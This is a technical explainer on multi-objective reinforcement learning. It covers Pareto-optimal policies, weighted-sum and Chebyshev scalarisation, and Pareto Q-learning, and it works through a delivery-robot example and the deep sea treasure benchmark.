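# Multi-objective reinforcement learning, Pareto-optimal policies and the Lagrange multiplier

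## Vector rewards and what it means for a policy to be Pareto-optimal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces this single number with several, one for each objective the designers care about. A controller for a dam may receive one reward for meeting farmers' demand for water and another for keeping the lake below flood level. Where objectives conflict, no behaviour is best on all of them, so researchers look for behaviours that cannot gain on one objective without losing on another. Economists and engineers call these Pareto-optimal, after Vilfredo Pareto.

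Dynamic programming solves a decision problem by working backwards from later steps to earlier ones. Around 1980, researchers began to extend it to several criteria. Daellenbach and Kluyver (1980) used it to find all Pareto-optimal routes through a network, and White (1982) applied it to problems with no fixed end. Both methods need a complete model of the environment. Methods that learn from experience followed in the late 1990s, and for some time the literature stayed fragmented, with authors solving different problems under the same name. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014; first released in 2013) classified the methods by what each assumes about the user. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021 preprint; published in a journal in 2022) took the same approach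 to advising practitioners.

### One reward

The usual model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (for a robot, its position and battery level), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each such step. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

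A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: it fixes the probability of each action in each situation. A deterministic policy leaves nothing to chance, and a stationary policy depends only on the present state, not on the time or on what happened before. The discounted sum of the rewards in one run is the return, and the expected return is the value of the policy π:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t} \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

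The Q-function makes this finer. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Q-learning, an algorithm by Watkins and Dayan, keeps a table of estimates of the best achievable Q-values and corrects one entry after every step. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, give the rule as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

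where s′ is the next state and α the learning rate. The entry moves part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted best entry in the next state. Once the table has settled, the agent picks the action with the largest entry.

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on two properties of a single numerical reward. Rewards add up along a run, so the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Numbers are also ordered, so at least one action in each state has the highest value. Together, these properties ensure that at least one deterministic stationary policy is optimal, so more complicated policies can usually be ignored.

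### Several rewards

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs in one place only: the reward $\mathbf{r}_t$ is a vector, with one component for each objective. Returns and values become vectors too. The value vector of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards, one number for each objective:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \mathbf{r}_{t} \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

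The Q-function also becomes vector-valued. The maximum in the Q-learning rule is then no longer well defined, because one vector can be larger in some components and smaller in others.

A delivery robot might have two objectives. The first is delivery reward, which is higher for quicker deliveries. The second is hazard cost, which covers collisions and damage and is negated so that higher values are better for both objectives. The robot has three deterministic routes, each of which is a policy with a value vector.

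| Route | Delivery reward | Minus hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −8 |
| Middle | 5 | −5 |
| Slow | 2 | 0 |

One value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \left(\forall i: V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'}\right) \text{ and } \left(\exists i: V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'}\right)$$

The routes' rewards for delivery and hazards are (10, −8) for Fast, (5, −5) for Middle and (2, 0) for Slow. In each pair, the route that is better on delivery is worse on hazards, so no route dominates another and all three are Pareto-optimal. A fourth route worth (4, −6) would not be Pareto-optimal, because Middle is better on both objectives, although neither Fast nor Slow would dominate it.

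The Pareto front consists of the value vectors of all policies that no other policy dominates, here the three rows of the table. Felten and colleagues call these policies the Pareto set and their values the front, while both surveys use "front" for the policies themselves.

Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on which other policies are allowed, so a policy can stop being Pareto-optimal without any change in the environment. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White with a single state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. All three choices are Pareto-optimal if the agent must always repeat the same action. But with γ = 0.9, alternating between the first two actions is worth about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates the (10, 10) from always taking the third. Similarly, the robot's three routes are Pareto-optimal among themselves, but Middle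 could be dominated if the robot may also choose its route at random.

### Why a choice by the user remains

With one reward, each policy has a single value from a given start, so for any two policies, either one is better or they tie. Dominance among vectors gives only a partial order. It ranks some pairs, such as Middle and the fourth route, but leaves others unranked, and more training does not change that. Going from Slow to Middle adds 3 units of delivery reward and 5 of hazard cost, while going from Middle to Fast adds 5 units of delivery reward and 3 of hazard cost. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on the people who run the robot and the people it meets.

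A utility function, which older papers call a scalarisation function, expresses such a judgement as a formula that maps each value vector to one number, so that any two policies can be compared. The simplest is a weighted sum, with a fixed weight for each objective, but preferences can take other forms. Suppose the operator measures safety as the margin below a hazard cost of 10, and wants both a decent delivery reward and a decent margin, with neither making up for a lack of the other. The utility min(delivery reward, 10 − hazard cost) captures this preference. Fast scores min(10, 2) = 2, Slow scores min(2, 10) = 2, and Middle scores min(5, 5) = 5.

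Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is a serious objection to multi-objective reinforcement learning. According to this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. If so, vector rewards are unnecessary, because one can choose the utility function first, use it to define a single reward, and run ordinary reinforcement learning.

Roijers and colleagues reply that folding the rewards into one takes two steps, either of which may fail. First, somebody must know the utility function before training starts. In one of their examples, a public transport system trades commuters' time against pollution, which is priced by a tradable credit whose price moves constantly. Computing a new plan every day may be infeasible, whereas a set of policies computed once can hold a suitable one for each price. In another example, a committee must decide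 on a new railway line that would spoil a view. Roijers and colleagues concede that one could price the view by the fall in the value of nearby houses, but this forces people to weigh hypothetical exchanges in advance, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives.

The other step is to build a scalar reward whose expected sum equals the utility, which soon becomes difficult when the utility is not a weighted sum. Suppose the utility is the smaller of two reward totals, and a run brings the rewards (3, 0) and then (0, 3). The utility of the total is 3, but applying the utility to each reward separately and adding the results gives 0. Adding a record of past rewards to the state may fix this, but the state space can then grow too large to handle. None of these difficulties arises when the utility is a known weighted sum, so Sutton's view has no drawback in that case.

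Hayes and colleagues also object to leaving the choice of trade-off to the engineer. In common practice, an engineer writes a scalar reward, watches the resulting behaviour, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer sees only a few of the possible trade-offs and guesses at a decision that may belong to a government or a patient. As evidence, Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a transmission part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one scalar reward and got acceptable results; the second tried several utility functions and found better policies. The comparison shows that hand-tuning can miss better policies, but it covers only two studies of one machine, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

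If the preference is unknown during training, the output has to be a set of policies. A coverage set contains a best policy for every preference in a stated family. If the family is all preferences under which improving an objective never makes a policy worse, the coverage set needs one policy for each point on the Pareto front. For the robot, it needs all three routes, because the operator with the margin rule wants Middle and other operators could want Fast or Slow. For the narrower family of weighted sums, a convex coverage set is enough, and it can be smaller.

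Both surveys therefore recommend starting from what is known about the user, deciding which kinds of policy are acceptable, and deriving the required set of policies from that. They contrast this "utility-based" approach with an "axiomatic" one that takes the Pareto front as the goal from the outset. Three of the first survey's four authors also wrote the second, so their agreement is not independent support. The practical argument is still good. Roijers and colleagues note that the number of undominated solutions typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Starting from the user can avoid computing and reading through thousands of policies that no plausible user would pick. Objectives with a fixed limit, such as a maximum permitted cost, fall outside the scheme, since a policy that breaks the limit ranks below every policy that keeps it, whatever else it achieves.

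### Average outcomes and single runs

A value vector is an average over runs. The hazard cost of 8 on the Fast route may be 8 on every trip, or 80 on one trip in ten and nothing on the other nine. The value vector is (10, −8) either way. Whether the difference matters depends on whether the user's utility u applies to the average or to each run, and the two possibilities have confusingly similar names. The scalarised expected return (SER) applies the utility to the average outcome; the expected scalarised return (ESR) applies it to each run and averages afterwards:

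$$\text{SER: } u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\mathbf{r}_t\right]\right) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\mathbf{r}_t\right)\right]$$

In an example from Roijers and colleagues, simplified here by omitting a discount factor common to all returns, utility is the product of the return's two components. One action gives a return of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the other always gives (1, 1). The first action's average return is (1.5, 1.5), which has a utility of 2.25, compared with 1 for the second, so the first is better when judged by average return. But any single run of the first action has a utility of 0, so a user who will have only one run should take the second.

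The choice therefore depends on the user's circumstances. If the same person uses the policy many times and the returns accumulate, the average is what matters. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a lenient employer can be late on some days and early on others, whereas one whose employer fines every late arrival needs each journey to go well. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient weighing a cure against side effects, who gets one course of treatment and has no interest in the average over other patients. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) uses the average because its agents meet repeatedly. Both cases can apply to the delivery robot, since its owner may look at a year of trips while a pedestrian may meet it only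 once.

For weighted sums the distinction disappears, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. For other utilities, the single-run criterion is also harder to optimise. The best next action may depend on the rewards already collected in the run, which plain Q-learning does not track. Suppose again that the utility is the smaller of two totals, and that the agent can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5) to them. If the totals are (3, 3), adding (4, 4) gives a utility of 7 and adding (0, 5) gives 3. If they are (5, 0), the same additions give 4 and 5, so the second action is better even though the environment is in the same state.

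This may partly explain why research has concentrated on averages. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), work on single agents usually uses the average-outcome criterion, while the literature on multi-objective games mostly applies utility to single outcomes. The same paper calls the single-run criterion naturally risk-aware, because utility is applied to the full size of a rare disaster before any averaging. The issue also arises outside reinforcement learning. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats the two criteria as special cases of a general question in optimisation under uncertainty: whether to summarise the risk first and then combine the objectives, or the reverse.

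Pareto dominance between value vectors compares policies by their average outcomes. A policy on the Pareto front with a low hazard cost is therefore safe only on average, and its worst trip could still be very hazardous. For the single-run criterion, Hayes and colleagues still listed a coverage set as an open problem in their 2021 preprint. A few months later, *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) proposed a solution concept for it.

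### Comparing sets of policies

To compare algorithms that return sets of policies, researchers need to score each set as a whole. The most common score is the hypervolume, which is the size of the region that the set's value vectors dominate, bounded below by a fixed reference point that is worse than all of them. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

For the robot, let the reference point be (0, −10). Measured from there, Fast spans a rectangle 10 wide and 2 high, Middle one of 5 by 5, and Slow one of 2 by 10. The rectangles overlap, so we add up the area under their combined outline in vertical strips. The outline is 10 high from 0 to 2 on the delivery axis, which gives 20. It is 5 high from 2 to 5, which adds 15, and 2 high from 5 to 10, which adds 10. The hypervolume is 45, and it would be 36 without Middle.

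A larger hypervolume generally goes with a better set, and the hypervolume of the true front, if known, is the maximum any algorithm can reach. But hypervolume isn't measured in units that users care about, and it depends on the reference point. With the reference point at (0, −10), removing either Fast or Slow reduces the area by 10. If the reference point moves down to (0, −20) and the policies stay the same, the total area becomes 145, and removing Fast reduces it by 60, while removing Slow still reduces it by 10. Hayes and colleagues also object that an extra policy at the far end of the range can raise the hypervolume a great deal even if nobody wants it, while a valuable policy close to existing ones hardly raises it. They consider the measure inapplicable when users are known to value policies by a weighted sum of the objectives, because it gives credit for policies that no such user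 needs.

They recommend measures that start from the users. The expected utility metric, which Zintgraf and colleagues proposed in 2015, assumes a probability distribution over utility functions. Each user drawn from it picks the best policy in the set S, and the score is the average of what they get:

$$\text{EUM}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\max_{\pi \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\right]$$

Suppose the robot has three equally likely operators. One counts only delivery reward, takes Fast and gets a utility of 10. Another counts only hazard cost, takes Slow and gets 0. The third follows the margin rule, takes Middle and gets 5. The expected utility of the set of three routes is the average, 5. Without Middle, the third operator gets only 2, and the average falls to 4. Maximal utility loss measures the worst case instead of the average. For the set without Middle, it is 3, the third operator's loss.

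The two kinds of score can diverge. In a worked example, Hayes and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated dam with an evolutionary algorithm that tried 50 policies in each of 30 rounds. In the seventh round, the expected utility almost doubled, while the hypervolume rose by only 30 per cent. The expected utility is the more meaningful number if the assumed distribution of users is roughly right. In this example, users' utilities were weighted sums drawn uniformly, an assumption made more for convenience than from evidence about dam managers. Both scores are only as accurate as the value vectors used to compute them. A learning algorithm's estimates of these vectors are often noisy and sometimes biased, so Hayes and colleagues advise running every candidate policy afresh and measuring its returns before choosing one.

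## Which Pareto-optimal policies a weighted sum can find

The simplest way to search for Pareto-optimal policies is to train on a weighted sum of the rewards, with a weight $w_i$ for each objective:

$$r_w = \sum_i w_i\, r_i \qquad\text{so that}\qquad V_w^{\pi} = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}$$

Ordinary Q-learning on $r_w$ then searches for the policy with the highest weighted value. Training again with different weights can produce other policies.

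If every weight is positive, the best policy for the weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, give a short proof. Let π have the highest weighted value, and suppose that another policy π′ dominates it. Multiplying the inequalities in the definition of dominance by positive weights and adding them up gives

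$$\sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi'} > \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}$$

which contradicts the choice of π. The argument works for any class of policies, deterministic or random.

If an objective has a weight of zero, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, an operator who gives hazards no weight is indifferent between Fast, worth (10, −8), and a more dangerous route worth (10, −9), although Fast dominates it. The dangerous route is only weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no other route is better on every objective.

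### Routes that no weights select

Some deterministic policies, including one of the delivery robot's, are Pareto-optimal but not best for any weights. With two objectives, only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best, so we can write the score as delivery reward minus k times hazard. Here k is the amount of delivery reward that offsets one unit of hazard. A later section compares k with a Lagrange multiplier.

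| Route | Score | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 − 8k | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| Middle | 5 − 5k | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |
| Slow | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Fast wins when k is below 1 and Slow wins when it is above 1. Middle beats Slow only if k is below 0.6, and it beats Fast only if k is above 5/3. No value of k meets both conditions, so Middle never wins.

Researchers call a Pareto-optimal policy supported if it is best for at least one weighted sum, and unsupported otherwise. On a graph with one axis per objective, Fast and Slow lie on a straight line where delivery reward minus hazard cost equals 2. Middle is unsupported because it lies below this line. If its hazard cost were 2 instead of 5, it would lie above the line and be the best policy for every k between 5/6 and 3/2.

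The standard test case is deep sea treasure, a small grid world by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. A submarine starts at the surface and looks for treasure on the sea bed. One objective is the value of the treasure it reaches, which ends the run, and the other is time, with a reward of −1 for every move. Larger treasures lie further away. In the original version, the ten Pareto-optimal routes have these values:

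| Moves | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |

The furthest treasure is worth 123 units more than the nearest and takes 18 more moves to reach, which is about 6.8 units per extra move. If the weighted sum's penalty per move is smaller than that, the furthest treasure has the highest score (without discounting), and if it is larger, the nearest does. The other eight routes lie below the line between these two, some of them far below. An algorithm that learns deterministic policies from weighted sums can therefore return at most two of the ten. Since the true front is known, this failure is easy to detect, which makes the task a convenient benchmark. The task is also an extreme case, so it gives little indication of how many unsupported policies a typical problem has.

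### What randomising changes

Suppose the robot can pick its route at random before each trip, taking Fast with probability p and Slow otherwise. This is a mixture policy, and its value vector is the weighted average of the two routes' vectors, (2 + 8p, −8p). Every p from 3/8 to 5/8 gives a mixture that dominates Middle, whose vector is (5, −5). For example, p = 0.5 gives (6, −4). A mixture can also dominate a deterministic route in deep sea treasure. Heading for the furthest treasure with probability 8/9 and the nearest otherwise takes 17 moves and brings about 110 units of treasure on average, while the deterministic route of 17 moves brings 74.

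A stationary policy can achieve the same averages without fixing its plan at the start, provided that it may randomise its actions. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this by counting how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$x(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)\right], \qquad V_i = \sum_{s,a} r_i(s,a)\, x(s,a)$$

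The value vector depends on the policy only through these frequencies. For any policy, even one that depends on past states and actions, we can build a stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. This stationary policy has the same frequencies and therefore the same value vector.

In White's single-state example from the previous section, alternating between the rewards (3, 0) and (0, 3) at γ = 0.9 is worth about (15.8, 14.2). The first action has a discounted frequency of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, which is about 5.26 out of a total of 10. A policy without memory that takes the first action with probability equal to this share (about 0.526) at every step, and the second action otherwise, has exactly the same value.

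Randomisation is sometimes necessary. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent chooses once between two states and stays there, earning 1 per step on the first objective in one state and on the second objective in the other. At a discount factor of 0.9, the deterministic policies have values (9, 0) and (0, 9), and memory cannot help because the agent makes no further choices. Choosing the state by a fair coin toss gives an expected value of (4.5, 4.5).

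With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, every Pareto-optimal stationary stochastic policy is best for some weights, none of them negative and not all zero. This follows from the frequencies, which cannot be negative and must satisfy linear equations that set the visits to each state equal to the flow into it. The solutions form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Value vectors are linear in the frequencies, so they form a convex set as well. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove this convexity by another route in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Because the set is convex, a straight line (with more objectives, a plane) separates each Pareto-optimal point from everything that would improve on it, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

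Lu and colleagues present this as a correction to a belief, held for more than a decade, that the achievable values have an irregular shape and that weighted sums must miss parts of the front. They cite both surveys as examples. But the belief is correct for deterministic policies, so the two sides are mostly describing different classes of policies. Lu and colleagues also note that convexity follows from older work on constrained decision processes.

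The result requires all objectives to have the same discount factor. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that when discount factors differ, there may be no stationary policy that comes close to the best achievable sum, even with finitely many states and actions. The result also concerns averages over runs. An operator who applies the margin rule to the average outcome gets min(6, 6) = 6 from the half-and-half mixture and 5 from Middle. If the operator applies the rule to each trip instead, and each route's outcome is the same every time, the mixture is worth 2 on every trip and Middle is still worth 5. Middle, the unsupported route, is then the best of the three, and no mixture replaces it.

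### Policies that need memory

White (1982), in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes*, extended dynamic programming to vector rewards by giving each state a set of undominated value vectors instead of a single best value. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, shows that White's equations can produce vectors that no policy in the class he considered achieves, a difficulty related to policy memory.

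The counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions, which allows 64 deterministic policies that depend only on the time and the current state. A full search of these policies finds six Pareto-optimal value vectors. White's equations give thirteen, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the 64 policies attains. The equations combine the best continuations from each possible next state, and these continuations may require different actions in the same state later. To carry out such a plan, the agent has to remember which states it visited earlier.

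The equations are correct if policies can depend on the states already visited. Mifrani also proves them correct for policies without this memory if actions have deterministic outcomes, or if the process has at most three time steps, including the final one, when the agent no longer acts. The problem never arises with a single reward, because the same continuation is best no matter how the agent reached its current state.

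Requiring policies to be deterministic and memoryless also makes the computation harder. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether some policy achieves a given value vector takes polynomial time. For deterministic memoryless policies the same question is NP-complete, and Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) prove that this holds even with two objectives. They study deterministic policies anyway because these are easier to implement.

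### Why weights give poor control

Even when a weighted sum can reach the whole front in theory, it is hard to control which policy it finds. At k = 1, Fast, Slow and every mixture of the two score exactly 2. At k = 0.99 the best policy is pure Fast, and at k = 1.01 it is pure Slow. An operator who wants the half-and-half mixture would have to set k to exactly 1, and the algorithm could still return any of the tied policies. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to a corner of the achievable set, which a deterministic policy can attain, while almost all Pareto-optimal values lie between the corners.

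They fix this by adding a strongly concave term to each reward, namely the entropy of the action probabilities multiplied by a constant α. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. The term curves the flat sides of the front outwards, so each choice of weights has only one best value vector, and a small change in the weights changes that vector only slightly.

If we treat the robot's choice of route as a single decision and set α = 1, the best probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The probability of Fast falls smoothly, from 65 per cent at k = 0.9 to 47 per cent at k = 1 and 29 per cent at k = 1.1. However, the robot also takes Middle on about 6 per cent of trips, although the mixture of Fast and Slow is better. With a smaller α, the robot takes Middle less often, but the sudden jump returns.

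Lu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, with five training runs each, and it beat two earlier weighted-sum methods on all four. With α = 0.8, though, final performance dropped on one robot. They measured the average return under randomly drawn weights close to equal weighting, so the experiments show that training became more reliable for those weights, but not that the method finds policies across the whole Pareto front.

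### Measuring the distance from an ideal point

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) can select unsupported policies. It starts from an ideal point, made up of the best value attainable on each objective separately. For the robot this is (10, 0), which no route reaches. The score of a policy is its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point, and lower is better. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, write it as

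$$\text{TCH}_{\lambda}(\pi) = \max_i\; \lambda_i \left(V_i^{*} + \iota - V_i^{\pi}\right)$$

where $V_i^*$ is the best value on objective i, the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and ι is a small positive number that keeps every shortfall above zero.

Ignoring ι, Fast falls short by 0 on delivery and 8 on hazards, Middle by 5 on both, and Slow by 8 on delivery and 0 on hazards. With equal weights, their largest weighted shortfalls are in the ratio 8 to 5 to 8, so Middle wins because its largest shortfall is the smallest. It wins whenever the weight on delivery is between about 0.38 and 0.62.

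The same approach works for any Pareto-optimal policy. If each weight is inversely proportional to the policy's shortfall on that objective, all its weighted shortfalls are equal. Any policy with a lower score would have a smaller shortfall on every objective, so it would dominate the Pareto-optimal policy, which is impossible.

Chebyshev scores can tie even when one policy dominates the other, so the method may return a policy that is only weakly Pareto-optimal. For example, a safer version of Middle worth (5, −3) would have shortfalls of 5 and 3. Only the larger shortfall counts, so at equal weights this version would tie with Middle despite dominating it.

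The effect of the weights also depends on the units. In deep sea treasure, the ideal point is 124 units of treasure in one move. Shortfalls from this point reach 123 in treasure but only 18 in moves, so equal weights select the furthest treasure. If we first divide each shortfall by its range, equal weights select the treasure of 50 at 14 moves, one of the eight that a weighted sum misses.

### Why the usual update fails

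A Chebyshev score cannot simply replace the reward in Q-learning. The Bellman update in Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the best continuation, which assumes that the best continuation does not depend on what happened earlier. Under a Chebyshev score, it can depend on the rewards already collected, as it did in the previous section when the score was the smaller of two totals.

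One solution is to give the agent the missing information. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2023) derive a Bellman equation for nonlinear utilities of single runs. The equation tracks the time and the reward accumulated so far, which makes the problem larger.

For average outcomes, Qiu and colleagues use the fact that the largest of several numbers is also their largest weighted average:

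$$\text{TCH}_{\lambda}(\pi) = \max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i \lambda_i \left(V_i^{*} + \iota - V_i^{\pi}\right), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

For fixed w, minimising this expression over policies is an ordinary weighted-sum problem with weights $w_i\lambda_i$, so the Bellman update works again. The algorithm repeatedly raises $w_i$ for the objectives with the largest weighted shortfalls, finds the best policy for the new weights, and runs that policy to collect data. Along the way, it also learns the ideal point by training a separate policy for each objective. It outputs a mixture of all the main policies it found.

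For the robot with equal preferences, the procedure alternates between Fast and Slow. While Fast is the current policy, its hazard shortfall raises the weight on hazards until Slow becomes best, and then the weight on delivery rises. Over many rounds the mixture approaches half Fast and half Slow, with shortfalls of 4 on both objectives, better than Middle's 5. The procedure never selects Middle, because every round optimizes a weighted sum. The algorithm gives good control over the mixture, but it doesn't find unsupported deterministic policies, even though the Chebyshev score would select them. Qiu and colleagues restrict their guarantees to stochastic policies and leave efficient learning of deterministic ones as an open problem.

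*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a related method to maximise the lowest-scoring objective. For each weight vector, an ordinary Bellman update gives the best weighted value. This value is a convex function of the weights, and the method searches for its minimum. For the operator with the margin rule, let w be the weight on delivery reward and 1 − w the weight on the safety margin. Fast scores 2 + 8w, Middle 5 and Slow 10 − 8w. The best of these scores reaches its minimum of 6 at w = 0.5. The half-and-half mixture of Fast and Slow scores 6 on both objectives, which no single route does.

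### A smooth version, and what learning costs

The maximum in the Chebyshev score has sharp corners, which makes it awkward to optimise. The smooth Tchebycheff score replaces it with

$$\text{STCH}^{\mu}_{\lambda}(\pi) = \mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i\left(V_i^{*} + \iota - V_i^{\pi}\right)}{\mu}\right)$$

where m is the number of objectives and μ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. It exceeds the original score by at most μ log m. Every shortfall now contributes a little, which breaks the tie between Middle and its safer version in favour of the safer one.

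For deterministic policies, μ has to be small for minimizing the score to find policies like Middle. With λ = (0.5, 0.5) and ι close to zero, Middle has the lowest score at μ = 1, about 3.2 compared with about 4.0 for the other two routes. At μ = 10, Middle scores 9.4 and the others score 9.1, so Middle is no longer the minimum. The switch happens near μ = 3.8. When μ is large, the score behaves almost like a weighted sum, so it again misses policies like Middle.

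Qiu and colleagues prove the following coverage results, where each score runs through all positive weights:

| Score | Pareto-optimal stochastic policies | Pareto-optimal deterministic policies | Excludes merely weakly optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All | Some | Yes |
| Chebyshev | All | All | No |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | All | All, if μ is small enough | Yes |

The table describes the exact optima of each score, but a learning algorithm only approximates them. With S states, A actions and runs of H steps, the algorithm for the original Chebyshev score needs on the order of $mH^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ runs, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within ε of the best score for one preference. Halving ε takes four times as many runs, and the algorithm must explore again for each new preference.

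A second algorithm explores only once, without using any preference. It seeks out the states and actions it has the least data on, which takes on the order of $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ runs, and can then compute a policy for any preference from the stored data. By these bounds, exploring once takes fewer runs when the number of preferences exceeds roughly H²/m, or 200 for runs of 20 steps with two objectives. This threshold is only a rough guide because both figures are upper bounds with unknown constants. The smooth score reduces the computation needed after exploration, unless μ is very small, but the amount of exploration still grows as 1/ε².

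These guarantees apply to problems small enough to list every state in a table. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine a weighted Chebyshev score with an actor-critic method, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. With suitable learning rates, the data needed for each preference again grows as 1/ε², and they find that it also depends on the smallest weight in the preference. They guarantee only a Pareto-stationary policy, which no small adjustment can improve on all objectives at once, though a very different policy may still dominate it.

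## Learning the set of Pareto-optimal values directly

Some methods learn all the undominated value vectors in one run, without using preferences during training as the methods in the previous section do. White's dynamic programming does this when a complete model of the environment is available. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, which does it from experience. The algorithm compares vectors by dominance, without adding objectives together, so it can find unsupported policies such as the robot's Middle route if the agent tries every action in every state often enough.

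### Updating a set of vectors

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action. Pareto Q-learning has a set of vectors instead. Each vector estimates the value of taking action a in state s and then following one particular plan. The algorithm builds the set from two parts, which it stores separately:

$$Q_{\text{set}}(s,a) = \bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) \oplus \gamma\, N(s,a), \qquad N(s,a) = \text{ND}\Big(\bigcup_{a'} Q_{\text{set}}(s',a')\Big)$$

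Here $\bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a)$ is the average reward vector the agent has received for taking $a$ in $s$, and $N(s,a)$ contains the undominated vectors available in the next state $s'$. The sign $\oplus$ adds a vector to every member of a set, and ND deletes every vector that another member dominates.

Suppose taking a in s earns (0, −1), there is no discounting, and the agent then chooses between two actions. One has the set {(4, −3), (2, −2)} and the other {(3, −3), (1, 0)}. The algorithm pools the four vectors and deletes (3, −3), because (4, −3) is better on the first objective and equal on the second. None of the remaining three dominates another. Adding (0, −1) to each gives {(4, −4), (2, −3), (1, −1)}, which is the new set for a in s.

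After every step in the environment, the agent recomputes $N(s,a)$ from the current sets in s′ and corrects the average reward, where n is the number of times it has taken a in s:

$$\bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) \leftarrow \bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) + \frac{\mathbf{r} - \bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a)}{n}$$

Pareto Q-learning stores the parts separately because a standard Q-learning update moves an old estimate part of the way towards a new one, and with sets it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one. Van Moffaert and Nowé considered labelling the vectors in the next state and copying the labels back, so that the next update could match each old vector with a new one. But the sets change during learning. Suppose the agent discovers a plan worth (3, −1) in the next state. It dominates (2, −2), so the old vector (2, −3) in s no longer has a match, and the new plan has no match in s. With labels,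 learning would have to start again for such vectors. Pareto Q-learning instead rebuilds the set in s as {(4, −4), (3, −2), (1, −1)}.

Van Moffaert and Nowé do not formally prove that the algorithm converges. They argue that White's repeated deletion of dominated vectors converges when the model is known, and that the average rewards converge with enough samples.

### Ranking actions during training

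Q-learning agents usually explore with an ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest value. Here each action has a set of vectors instead of a single value, and two sets often have no clear order, so Van Moffaert and Nowé tried three ways to score them.

The hypervolume rule prefers the action whose set dominates the largest region. In the example, with the reference point at (0, −5), the next state's first action scores 10 and its second scores 9. If the reference point moves to (−2, −5), the scores become 16 and 19, so the rule prefers the second action. Van Moffaert and Nowé recommend using the worst possible value on each objective as the reference point, but the agent's exploration still depends on this choice.

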